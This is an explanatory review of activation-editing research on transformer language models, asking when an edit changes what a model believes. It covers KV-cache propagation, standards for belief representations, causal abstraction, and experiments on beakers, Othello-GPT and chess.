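# When does editing a model's activations change what it believes? Coherent later behaviour as the test

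## Background: how activations are edited and how an edit reaches later text

Activation editing changes a neural network's behaviour by changing its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output, while it runs. Each new input produces a new set of activations, and an edit overwrites or shifts some of them. The edit does not change the input or the network's weights (the fixed parameters set by training). Researchers use such edits to control a model's behaviour, for instance to make it more polite, and to find out which activations a behaviour depends on.

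Much of this research concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most of them use the transformer architecture, and what an edit can do depends a good deal on how a transformer moves information.

### How a transformer produces text

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose the input is the opening of a very short story:

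> Anna puts the key in drawer A. Drawer B holds some coins.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers with general information about the token and its position but nothing yet about the words around it. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give a longer account in plain language, and they stress that layers add to this running vector without erasing what earlier layers put there. Its name is the residual stream, and there is one for every token. Writing $h_i^{(\ell)}$ for the stream of token $i$ as it enters layer $\ell$:

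$$h_i^{(\ell+1)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \text{attention output} + \text{MLP output}$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works inside a single token's stream. It combines information already there and adds associated facts, such as the city that goes with "Golden Gate Bridge". Attention is the part that moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query vector $q$ from the current token, and a key vector $k_j$ and a value vector $v_j$ from every token $j$ up to and including the current one. (These keys have nothing to do with the key in the drawer.) The better a key matches the query, the more weight its value gets in the head's output:

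$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\left(\frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. If the story continues "The key is in drawer", a head at the last token can have a query that matches the key vector stored at "A", and the head will then copy information from that position into the current stream.

Attention lets a token draw on earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out. To produce the next token, the model converts the final state of that position's stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities, picks one token and appends it to the text. It then repeats the process on the longer text.

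The model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. Apart from the text itself, this cache is all that a standard transformer retains from processing the earlier tokens.

### Probes, patching and steering

A probe reads activations without changing them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes probing as training a simple function, typically a linear one, to predict a human-interpretable fact from a network's internal activations. An experimenter could collect activations at the end of the first sentence in thousands of variants of the story, then train a classifier to predict which drawer holds the key. If the classifier succeeds, the key's location is decodable from the activations, but the model might never use that information. Li and colleagues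 note that probing studies therefore typically add interventions to test whether the representation plays a causal role in the output.

Patching, one such intervention, copies activations from one run into another. The experimenter runs the story with "drawer B" in the first sentence, saves the activations at the letter, runs the original story, and pastes the saved activations over those at "A". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the patched run as a third forward pass, after the two that supply the activations. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used patching on stories about boxes. They took activations from a run on "Box S contains the sock", pasted them into a run on "Box S contains the cup", and counted how often the answer changed from "cup" to "sock". Repeating this for each token position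 and layer maps where the information that matters for the answer is located.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. The usual recipe, as Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, set it out, starts from $N$ pairs of prompts $(p^+, p^-)$ that differ in the property of interest. The steering vector at layer $\ell$ is the average difference in activations between the members of a pair, and the edit adds a multiple of it:

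$$s_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(p^+,\,p^-)} \left[ f_\ell(p^+) - f_\ell(p^-) \right], \qquad h_\ell^* = h_\ell + c\, s_\ell$$

Here $f_\ell(p)$ is the activation that prompt $p$ produces at layer $\ell$, and $c$ sets the strength of the edit. In the drawer example, $p^+$ would be stories in which an object goes into drawer B, and $p^-$ the same stories with drawer A. Experimenters commonly choose the layer and strength by trying a grid of values, so they may well have picked the edit because it produced the output they wanted, which is one reason to interpret its success cautiously.

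In the best-known case of steering, researchers at Anthropic used a separate network, trained to split activations into interpretable parts, to find a direction in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures. They then held the direction's activation at ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the model was asked about its physical form, it replied "I am the Golden Gate Bridge", whereas it ordinarily answers that it has no physical form.

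### Two routes from an edit to later text

Many steering methods reapply the edit at every token the model generates, so its effect doesn't have to persist from one token to the next. Once the edit stops, it can affect later text only if something carries its effect forward. In a standard transformer, two things could do this.

One way an edit reaches later text is through attention to the edited activations. Suppose an experimenter edits the stream at "A" as it leaves layer 12. Everything the model computes in that stream from layer 13 upward changes, including the cached keys and values. Later tokens that attend to "A" in those layers read the altered keys and values. Belitsky and colleagues describe the spread as vertical through the layers and horizontal into future tokens. The keys and values from the lower layers stay the same, because a head can read other streams only as they are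 at its own layer. A model's answer can depend heavily on a few attention links. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) reports a test in which a model read which item was in which box and then had to say where one of the items was. Blocking attention from the last token to the item's name in the question, in layers 11 to 16 only, cut accuracy from 98% to 37%. Also blocking attention to the token after the name cut it to 6%.

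The other route is the text the model has already written. If the edit makes the model write "The key is in drawer B", that sentence becomes part of the context, and the model processes it like any other sentence. It would remain there even if an experimenter rebuilt the cache without the edit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that a model's past mistakes in its context lead to further mistakes. It also found that, on a task that needs no long memory, showing Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns improved its performance significantly.

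An edit can affect later text through the words the model has already written, which makes it harder to tell whether the edit changed what the model takes to be true. If an edited model writes that the key is in drawer B and then reasons correctly from that sentence, it may be doing only what an unedited model would do with the same sentence in its prompt.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, measured the two routes separately. Their models wrote short passages about two "zones" with meaningless labels, six turns for each. During the turns for one zone, they added a steering vector built from passages about pleasant and unpleasant feelings. They then switched the steering off and asked the model which zone to continue in. To isolate the effect of the words, they reran the same transcript without steering and measured the preference that remained. Any difference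 from the preference under the original cache had to come from the stored activations. Both effects grew with the strength of the steering. In a second experiment, the model wrote every passage unsteered, and they applied steering only while it reprocessed the finished text. The choice still shifted by a similar amount, although the text was identical between conditions. The attention route, through the stored activations, worked robustly in five of the seven models tested.

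It is less clear what the stored activations had changed. When Berg and Kaiser asked the models to repeat the first passage about a zone word for word, most were about as accurate under strong steering as under weak steering. The edit had changed which zone the model favoured but left its record of the text largely intact. An edit's effect can therefore continue after the edit ends, through activations alone, even if no stated fact has changed.

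Other experiments that prevent the edit from changing the printed text also suggest that it can reach later text through the cache. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters towards a concept such as "death" or "programming" while it processed a fixed first exchange, removed the steering, and then asked whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how such detection might work, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. Without the document, the probabilities were 0.3% and 0.2%, so an edit can leave a trace in the cache that barely affects the answer.

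In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply. When asked about it, the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected a "bread" vector into the activations before that reply, the model described the word as intentional.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, moved the cache between models. They fine-tuned (further trained) small language models on a dozen narrow behaviours, then had the original model generate text using the fine-tuned model's cache. Habits such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests generally transferred, but skills such as extracting structured records from text mostly did not. Those skills seem to depend on the fine-tuned weights during generation.

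In ordinary use, an edit can affect later text by both routes, and it is hard to tell which is responsible. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered only the last token of the prompt, or a span of a few tokens starting there, and then stopped. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of steering throughout. In one example, the model's first word was "Sorry", and a refusal followed. The steering may have caused the refusal by leaving a lasting internal state, or the word "Sorry" may have been enough, since a refusal usually follows that opening. Zhu and Zhu say that their experiments do not distinguish between these two explanations.

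### What the unedited tokens still hold

An edit at one position does not change earlier positions. If the experimenter edits the residual stream at the full stop after "drawer A", the stream at "A" stays the same. Its keys and values are still in the cache, so any later token can attend to them and retrieve the old location.

Models do go back to original mentions like this. In one of Oh and Demberg's stories, box R contains a rabbit and box S a sock, someone swaps the two, and the model is asked what box R now contains. The model could update the contents of both boxes when it reaches the swap, or it could leave the original entries alone and work out the effect of the swap when the question arrives. In the Gemma and Llama models they studied, patching favoured the second account. Information about the boxes passed through the sentence about the swap, but the model retrieved the word "sock"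 from its first mention in the story.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, reached a similar conclusion with probes. Their stories put objects into boxes, take them out and move them from box to box, which is close to the business with the drawers. At the last token before the answer, linear probes on CodeLlama-13B could tell whether an object was in the box under discussion with almost 90% accuracy, where guessing gives about 50%. Probes for the location of every object, whichever box the question was about, stayed below 30% on the objects that the story had mentioned. The model seems to gather what it needs from earlier tokens once it is clear what the question is, and to keep no running inventory. (A linear probe can miss information in a more tangled form, so this is strong evidence and not quite proof.)

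This makes the key's location harder to edit. If the model keeps no running record of where objects are, there may be no single place to write "the key is in drawer B". An edit made while the model is answering can change that one answer, but on the next question the model will go back to the first sentence, where the activations still encode drawer A.

### The key, the drawer and the sack

Suppose an edit does seem to work. Right after the opening of the story, the experimenter asks where the key is, and the edited model answers "drawer B". In a fresh run with the same edit, and without letting the model print that answer first, the story goes on:

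> Anna empties drawer B into a sack. Where is the key?

After Anna empties drawer B into the sack, the key is still in drawer A in the story as written, but it is in the sack in the edited world, where it had been in drawer B. If the edit only made "B" a likelier answer, the model will answer "drawer B" again, which is wrong in both worlds. The answer "sack" suggests that the model applied the new event to the edited location, though it might also just favour the last container mentioned. An easy check is to have Anna empty drawer A instead, in which case the key should stay in drawer B. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, make the same distinction between an edit that biases the output and an edit that changes the state from which the model computes.

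An edit to a model's activations may change what the model takes to be true, or it may change only one output. The test is whether the model's later behaviour fits the edited world, including how that world would respond to events the edit never touched.

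## What a changed belief would have to do

To say that an edit changed a belief, we need an account of what counts as a belief in a neural network. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal tag in the activations that marks a sentence as true or false, and that the model uses, along with other information, to work out what to output. The better such a tag meets four requirements (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), the more it makes sense to treat it as a belief.

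### Requirements for a belief

Accuracy means that the tags are mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer, such as whether Paris is in France. If a model's beliefs were mostly wrong, they could hardly explain why it performs so well. But accuracy alone is weak evidence, because many other properties coincide with truth on any given set of sentences. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

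Coherence means that the tags are logically consistent. A model that believes the cup is to the right of the dog should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup, and should disbelieve the negation of either. Uniformity means that the same way of reading the tags works across subjects, from city locations to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model that tagged truth differently in every domain might still track it, but nobody could read off the model's beliefs on a new topic.

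Use means that the model relies on the tags when it produces output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain: an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence that it was using the belief. Use of grammatical information is easier to test. If an experimenter changes the model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead of "are". A belief has no such fixed effect. A model needs true beliefs whether it is trying to be honest or to deceive, but what it does with them also depends on its goal.

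Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposed three criteria for saying that activations represent a property of the input, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. The criteria are information, use and misrepresentation, and Harding ties each to an experiment. Activations carry information about a property if a probe can read it from them. The model uses that information if removing it makes the output worse in the way one would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. If erasing the information about number moves both probabilities to 50%, the model was using it. If the model switches to "was", the edit has disturbed something else.

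Misrepresentation means that the activations could, in principle, get the property wrong. Harding's example is a language model that wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. To test that explanation, the experimenter edits the activations to encode "waltzes" as a noun and checks whether the model becomes more likely to accept the sentence. In all these experiments the edit should leave other properties unchanged, which further probes can check. Experimenters can't check every property, so they have to pick the ones that matter and accept small changes in them.

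Philosophers disagree about whether misrepresentation should be on the list of criteria. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that on Dretske's theory a state can carry only true information, so if representing were the same as carrying information, error would be impossible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects to defining representation relative to a task, as Harding does, because the resulting claims are less general. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the criterion redundant because testing whether a model uses a representation already involves switching its truth value.

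The criterion is hard to avoid for activation edits, because an experimenter who edits the activations to represent the key as being in drawer B is deliberately making the model misrepresent the story. The objection about tasks also applies, since an edit that changes the answer to one question shows, at most, that the edited activations matter for that question.

An edit is mainly a test of use and misrepresentation. It can also test coherence, if the experimenter changes one belief and checks whether related beliefs change with it. To test uniformity, the experimenter can check whether an edit that flips the model's truth judgments for sentences about cities also flips them for sentences about plants. An edit reveals little about accuracy or information, which the experimenter can test with a probe and inputs with known answers.

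None of this covers how beliefs should change over time, which is what the story about the drawers and the sack turns on. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss the matter only briefly. On the standard Bayesian view, someone who starts with degrees of belief $P_0$ and learns $E$ should end up with

$$P_1(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid E)$$

They think it may be reasonable to expect something like this of a model within a single conversation. They leave the question open, partly because philosophers agree less about rules for belief over time than about rules for belief at one moment, and partly because researchers cannot yet measure such changes in models well. The drawer test requires only a world simple enough that its rules determine what happens next, which is much less than full Bayesian updating.

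### The standard in symbols

Call the facts that hold at a given moment the world state, $s$. The next event is $x$, and an update rule $u$ gives the world state that results from it. A read-out $r$ turns a world state into the answer to a question. An unedited model that follows the story correctly will output $r(u(s, x))$. If an edit has replaced $s$ with a different state $s^*$, the output should instead be

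$$r(u(s^*, x))$$

and this should hold for many different events and over several steps. In the story, $s$ has the key in drawer A and $s^*$ has it in drawer B. The table gives the correct answer to "Where is the key?" in each world, along with the answer from a model in which the edit has only made "drawer B" a likelier thing to say. That last kind of effect is an output bias.

| Next event | Original world | Edited world | Output bias |
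|---|---|---|---|
| None | drawer A | drawer B | drawer B |
| Anna empties drawer B into a sack | drawer A | sack | drawer B |
| Anna empties drawer A into a sack | sack | drawer B | drawer B |
| Anna swaps the contents of the drawers | drawer B | drawer A | drawer B |

The output bias matches the edited world in two of the four rows. One of these is the row with no further event, the only row that a one-step test covers. So the experimenter needs to test several events, and should score only those for which the answer differs between the two worlds.

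Shih and colleagues take both precautions. They count only cases where the original and edited states lead to different next states, and they change the next event while keeping the edit fixed to see whether the output changes to match. Asking about the coins is also useful, since the edit should not have moved them. This serves the same purpose as Harding's check on other properties, but uses questions instead of probes.

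Over several steps, the update rule applies to its own results:

$$s^*_{t+1} = u(s^*_t, x_{t+1})$$

If Anna empties drawer B into the sack and then carries the sack to the attic, the key should be in the attic. The cleanest way to test this is to supply all the events and ask one question at the end. If the model instead writes the continuation itself (a rollout), its later answers could follow from its own earlier sentences.

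Outside small artificial worlds, researchers rarely know the update rule. Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, get round this by comparing internal states according to what the model would go on to do with them. They save the activations $h$ at the end of a passage and only then choose an operation $k$, such as a query, a comparison or an update. For each operation in a set $\mathcal{K}$, they record the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs $y$. Together these form the state's signature:

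$$\Sigma(h) = \{\, p(y \mid \text{passage}, k) : k \in \mathcal{K} \,\}$$

Two states count as equivalent if their signatures are close on average across the operations. Some passages were built in pairs that share a current answer but should lead to different later answers, so a one-step test could not tell the paired passages apart.

An experimenter could apply the same idea to the drawers by asking a long list of follow-up questions in both the edited run and an ordinary run on a story actually written with "drawer B". If the responses match throughout, the edit has had the same effect as reading the sentence. This comparison doesn't require a known rule, but it cannot show that the model updates correctly, since both runs could make the same mistakes.

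It also matters whether different questions draw on the same stored information. If a model kept one record for "Where is the key?" and another for "Is the key with the coins?", an edit could change one and miss the other. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, Ma and colleagues found that a single shared code described the model's responses more economically than separate codes for each operation, by 0.216 and 0.294 nats (a unit of information). But when they tested the method on 16 small transformers they had built with known internal layouts, it identified 14 correctly and mistook one of the four models with separate codes for a model with a shared one.

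### Causal abstraction and world models

The theory of causal abstraction includes a more general form of the same standard. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) develops this theory as a foundation for research on the internal workings of neural networks. In the theory, a causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that fixes its value from the values of the others. An intervention overrides one of these rules and sets the variable directly. A neural network is a causal model with an enormous number of variables, its activations. The theory gives conditions under which a much simpler model, with variables such as "location of the key", faithfully describes the network.

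Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network and $\mathcal{H}$ for the simpler model. A map $\tau$ translates activations into values of the simple variables, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions on the network into interventions on the simple model. The description is faithful if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

$$\tau(\mathcal{L}_i) = \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}$$

where the subscript means "after the intervention". In words, editing the network and then translating the result gives the same values as making the corresponding change in the simple model and letting it run.

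The usual test is an interchange intervention, a form of patching in which a simple model predicts the result. The experimenter pastes activations from a run with "drawer B" into the network, sets the location to drawer B in the simple model, and checks whether both give the same output. Large networks never match perfectly. As *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains, researchers accept an approximate match and report the proportion of interventions on which the network and the simple model agree.

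To set the standard for edits, the simple model must contain a world state for each moment, the events in between, and the update rule that connects them. Without these, a high score means little. Geiger and colleagues show that even an ordinary behavioural test fits their framework, with a simple model that has two variables, the input and the output. If a third variable is added between them, the story determines the key's location and the location determines the answer. An output bias towards "drawer B" could score perfectly on that model, because it includes no later event that would make "drawer B" the wrong answer.

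Li and colleagues define a world model in a similar spirit. They split a network into an earlier part $f_1$, which turns the input into activations $z$, and a later part $f_2$, which turns the activations into output. The input comes from a world $w$ through some process of observation $\alpha$, such as a person writing down what happened. The network contains a world model if a simple function $g$, typically a linear probe, reads the right description of the world from the activations:

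$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi_1(w)$$

Here $\varphi_1(w)$ is the true description in simplified form, such as "the key is in drawer A". To rule out trivial cases, Li and colleagues require that no equally simple function could read the description from the input or from the output. For the world model to be causal, it must also determine some aspect of the network's output, so that $h(f_2(z)) = \varphi_2(g(z))$. Here $h$ picks out that aspect and $\varphi_2$ predicts it from the world model.

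Their main example is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When researchers held that neuron at one, the network wrote positive text, and when they held it at zero, it wrote negative text. The neuron therefore counts as a causal world model, although the experiment shows nothing about how the reviewer's mood would respond to, say, a refund. Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions for later work. To cover them, one would add the condition

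$$g(z_{t+1}) = u(g(z_t), x_{t+1})$$

and require it to hold after an edit to $z_t$ as well as in normal running.

Li and colleagues also explain why correct behaviour alone is not enough. A program could play perfect tic-tac-toe by looking up every sequence of moves in a table, but it would be odd to say that it had a model of the game. It would fail the standard for edits because it stores no board to edit. Failure is harder to interpret in a transformer because several layers may read and write the same information, so an edit at one layer may miss part of a state that the model does have.

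### Three claims about an edit

Shih and colleagues separate three claims that a successful edit might support. The weakest is that the answer changed. An experimenter can change the answer after the network's last layer by directly raising the score for "drawer B", so a changed answer alone is not evidence about how the model represents the story.

A stronger claim is that later computation changed. To support it, the experimenter edits an earlier layer and shows that the layers above respond. But they could respond for many reasons besides a changed belief. The edit might make the model more cautious, confuse it, or make it favour the letter B.

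The strongest claim, and the only one that requires the update rule, is that the edit changed a state variable. To test it, the experimenter writes in a new value, varies the next event, and checks that the output follows from the new value each time. Shih and colleagues produced such a state change in models they had trained to track positions in a small mathematical group. But a state change is much less than a belief in Herrmann and Levinstein's sense, because a model might apply its rule correctly to an edited position in one puzzle and have no general way of marking sentences as true.

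### Objections to the standard

The drawer story determines every answer in the table, but changing most facts leaves far more open. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the claim that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. A model that came to believe this could conclude that both are American, both are Canadian, or both come from somewhere else, and philosophers have no agreed way to choose. Stranger edits leave even more unsettled. If a model came to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it could also conclude that the Apollo missions brought back cheese and told the public it was rock, but it wouldn't have to. In cases like these, there is no single $s^*$ to compare the model with.

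The best reply is to test what all the candidate worlds have in common. Whichever country Obama and Trudeau come from, the model should name the same one for both. Where the candidates differ, the experimenter can use probabilities, as Hase and colleagues did in a small artificial world. They generated text about people and things listed in Wikidata and made some facts depend on others, so that where someone studied made certain occupations more likely, for example. They then trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on the text, edited its weights to change single facts, and used a Bayesian model to calculate what a rational reader would believe after each change.

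One edit changed the university that Grace Stone Coates had attended, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The model learned the new university but did not infer the new occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a second fact in this way, the model got the edited fact right every time and the second fact right 1% of the time.

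These were weight edits to a small model that may have memorised each person's occupation separately, so we can't use the 1% figure to predict how activation edits would work in larger models. But the experiment still answers the objection, because it set a precise target even though no edit determined the rest of the world with certainty.

The standard may also be too strict, since people's beliefs are not fully coherent either. Someone can believe that the shops are shut today and still set off to buy milk. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and ask only that a model's beliefs be coherent enough for the notion of belief to be useful. Hase and colleagues add that keeping beliefs coherent takes effort. A person who notices something odd does not stop everything to work out all that follows from it, and a model acting in the world shouldn't either.

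An edited model should be judged against the same model's performance when it learns the fact by reading, not against a perfect score. If a model that reads "drawer B" answers 85% of the follow-up questions correctly, an edited model should also get about 85% and make similar mistakes. This comparison also avoids blaming the edit for incoherence that was already there. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to one, but in the experiment by Hase and colleagues, the average error on this rule was 0.22 before editing and 0.23 afterwards. A model that does badly on the follow-up questions even after reading the fact is a poor subject for the test.

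Coherence may also be too easy a standard to meet, because role-play can be coherent. A model can write a consistent history in which Napoleon won at Waterloo without taking any of it to be true. Hase and colleagues discuss the view that language models only simulate the people who wrote their training text. If so, an edit might change what one simulated person believes but have no effect when the context leads the model to simulate someone else.

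Part of the reply is that the standard was only meant to establish a state change. In a story about drawers that is enough, since the model does not need to think that Anna exists. For claims about the real world, the experimenter can include inputs that end any pretence. They can tell the model to drop the role, ask it for a plan that will fail if the claim is false, or bring the subject up in an unrelated conversation. A model that was pretending should then go back to $s$. Researchers who implant false facts in models use such checks to measure belief depth, meaning how far an implanted claim behaves like ordinary knowledge.

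The reply does not work for a model that only simulates. No input will take such a model out of its role, so a permanent role will look the same from the outside as a belief. Hase and colleagues think that further training to give truthful answers may lead models to have beliefs of their own, but nobody knows to what extent it does.

The last difficulty is that, in the text, the key is still in drawer A. A model that goes back to the first sentence and drops the edited location may be doing what a careful reader should. Hase and colleagues make a related point that an edit comes with no source or supporting evidence, and people often want a model to doubt such claims. In their experiment, they gave every edit an explicit weight, as if the model had seen the new sentence 1,000 times, or just often enough to make it 95% probable. An activation edit has no obvious weight, so it is unclear how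 firmly the model should hold to the new location.

Where possible, the experimenter should remove the conflict, either by editing every position that encodes the old location or by choosing a fact that the text never states outright. If some conflict remains, how the model reverts is informative. A model that has reverted to the original story should consistently place the key in drawer A and only coins in the sack. If it places the key in drawer B when asked directly, but leaves it out of the sack when Anna empties drawer B, its answers together fit neither version of the story. Complete reversion is harder to interpret, because an edit that never changed the belief would produce the same answers. It helps to run the unedited model on a story that puts the key in drawer A in one sentence and drawer B in another, and to measure how often the model chooses each.

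## Is the next move legal in the edited world? Beakers, Othello and chess

Researchers first compared an edited network with an edited world in three small settings: beakers of coloured liquid, the board game Othello, and chess. Each has exact rules, so after changing one fact inside the network, an experimenter can work out which next moves the change should allow or forbid. These experiments are all one-step tests, meaning they check only the first output after the edit.

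### Splicing in an empty beaker

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, edited BART and T5, two small language models, each with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each input token into a vector, and the decoder writes the continuation while attending to those vectors. In the transformers described so far, a token can draw only on earlier tokens, but in an encoder it can draw on later ones too. The vectors for a text's opening sentence can therefore hold information about what happens at the end.

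Each text listed what was in seven beakers ("the second beaker has 2 green"), then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. The researchers trained the models to predict the next instruction. A linear probe on the words that first described a beaker identified its final contents about 75% of the time, compared with 63% for assuming that nothing had changed. On the words describing a different beaker, the probe did little better than guessing the most common outcome. Information about each beaker was therefore concentrated in the words that first described it, so the researchers could move it to another text.

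The splice had four steps:

1. Write an opening that lists the contents of the beakers, and make two copies. To one copy, add an instruction that drains beaker 1 completely. To the other, add an instruction that drains beaker 2.
2. Run the encoder on both texts and save the vectors. The opening words are identical, but the vectors for the description of beaker 2 differ, because only the second text leaves that beaker empty.
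3. In the vectors from the first text, replace those for the description of beaker 2 with the ones from the second text.
4. Let the decoder write the next instruction from this mixture.

The mixture should represent a situation in which both beakers are empty, although no real text produced it. The decoder should then stop generating instructions to drain, pour or mix either beaker. The table gives the percentages of instructions that were consistent with beaker 1 being empty, with beaker 2 being empty, and with both being empty.

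| Vectors given to the decoder | T5: both | T5: beaker 1 | T5: beaker 2 | BART: both | BART: beaker 1 | BART: beaker 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text that drains beaker 1 | 37.9 | 93.0 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 96.2 | 21.6 |
| Text that drains beaker 2 | 29.1 | 37.9 | 87.2 | 16.1 | 24.1 | 87.7 |
| Spliced | 75.4 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 57.7 | 86.7 | 64.8 |

After the splice, about a quarter of T5's instructions still used a beaker that should have been empty. But T5 made such mistakes without any splice. It used the drained beaker in 7.0% of its instructions after one text and in 12.8% after the other. If those errors simply add up, an ordinary text that drained both beakers would give about 80% consistent instructions, and the splice came within five points of that. (This is only an estimate, since the experiment had no such text.)

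The same calculation for BART gives about 84%, far above the 57.7% it reached. Most of BART's errors involved beaker 2, which it kept using in 35% of its instructions, possibly because the splice moved the description of beaker 2 but not the instruction that drained it. A decoder that relies partly on the vectors for "drain" would get no information about beaker 2 from them. The splice also did some damage by making both models use beaker 1 more often, although nobody had edited that beaker. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* calls the resulting state approximate, which seems fair for BART and a little harsh for T5.

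However, an instruction counts as consistent if it leaves the empty beakers alone, so an edit that only made the decoder less likely to mention beaker 2 would also score well. The experimenter could test for this by adding an instruction that pours something red into beaker 2. In the edited world, the beaker would then contain liquid and later instructions could use it, but a decoder biased against naming it would still be less likely to mention it.

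Emptying a beaker this way may also be easier than filling one. When the probe misread a beaker in BART, it predicted "empty" 63% of the time, and Li, Nye and Andreas suggest that the decoder may be too cautious for the same reason.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing a disc on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. One disc can therefore decide whether moves several squares away are legal.

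In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Its input was only the names of the squares in the order they were played, with no board or rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The researchers also trained a new network without the games that opened with C5, which make up a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

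"Emergent World Representations" tested whether its Othello network kept track of the board by training a probe with one hidden layer to classify each square as black, white or empty. The probe's error rate fell as low as 1.7% on the trained network, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights.

They then used the probe to edit the board. Let $x$ be the activations at the latest move, $p(x)$ the board that the probe reads from them, and $B'$ the same board with one disc changed. The edit moves $x$ in whatever direction brings the probe's reading closer to $B'$:

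$$x' = x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the reading is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step.

Making this change at one layer was not enough. In one example, the researchers changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, but at the sixth the probe showed the original colour again. The sixth layer could attend to earlier moves, whose activations still encoded the original game. The researchers therefore edited the latest move's activations again after each layer, from the fourth to the last.

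When the researchers edited only the deepest layers, the probe decoded the new board, but the predicted moves did not properly follow from it. They concluded that too few layers were left to work out the new moves. So when an edit is repeated from the middle layers all the way to the output, much of its effect must come from the middle layers, rather than from the last repetitions simply writing in the answer.

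For each test position, the researchers counted the legal moves on the edited board, took that number of the network's top predictions and compared the two lists. An error was either an illegal move on the network's list or a legal move missing from it. They tested 1,000 boards that could occur in a real game and 1,000 that could not:

| Edited board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
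|---|---|---|
| Reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable in play | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Since the two lists have the same length, every illegal move on the network's list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per board therefore means that at least 94% of the reachable boards had no errors, and at least 97% of the unreachable boards had none.

The unreachable boards are the harder test. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network could not have learned their legal moves during training. To list those moves correctly, it has to work them out from the discs on the board.

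### A simpler code, and where it matters

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler way to make the same edit. A linear probe for black and white discs is right only about 75% of the time, but a linear probe for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it is, reaches 99.6%. To flip a disc, they added the "mine" or "yours" direction for its square to the activations at every layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc with the "empty" direction reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

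They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had just flipped. When they subtracted this direction for one such disc, the network mostly predicted moves that would be legal if the disc had never flipped, with errors falling from 1.69 to 0.49. Of their edits, this comes closest to changing how a move affects the board, but it concerns a move already played and does not test how the network would handle the next one.

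The network seems to have ways of finding legal moves other than computing the board. From about the middle of a game, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares are left. But edits in this part of the game still reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was not relying on such rules alone.

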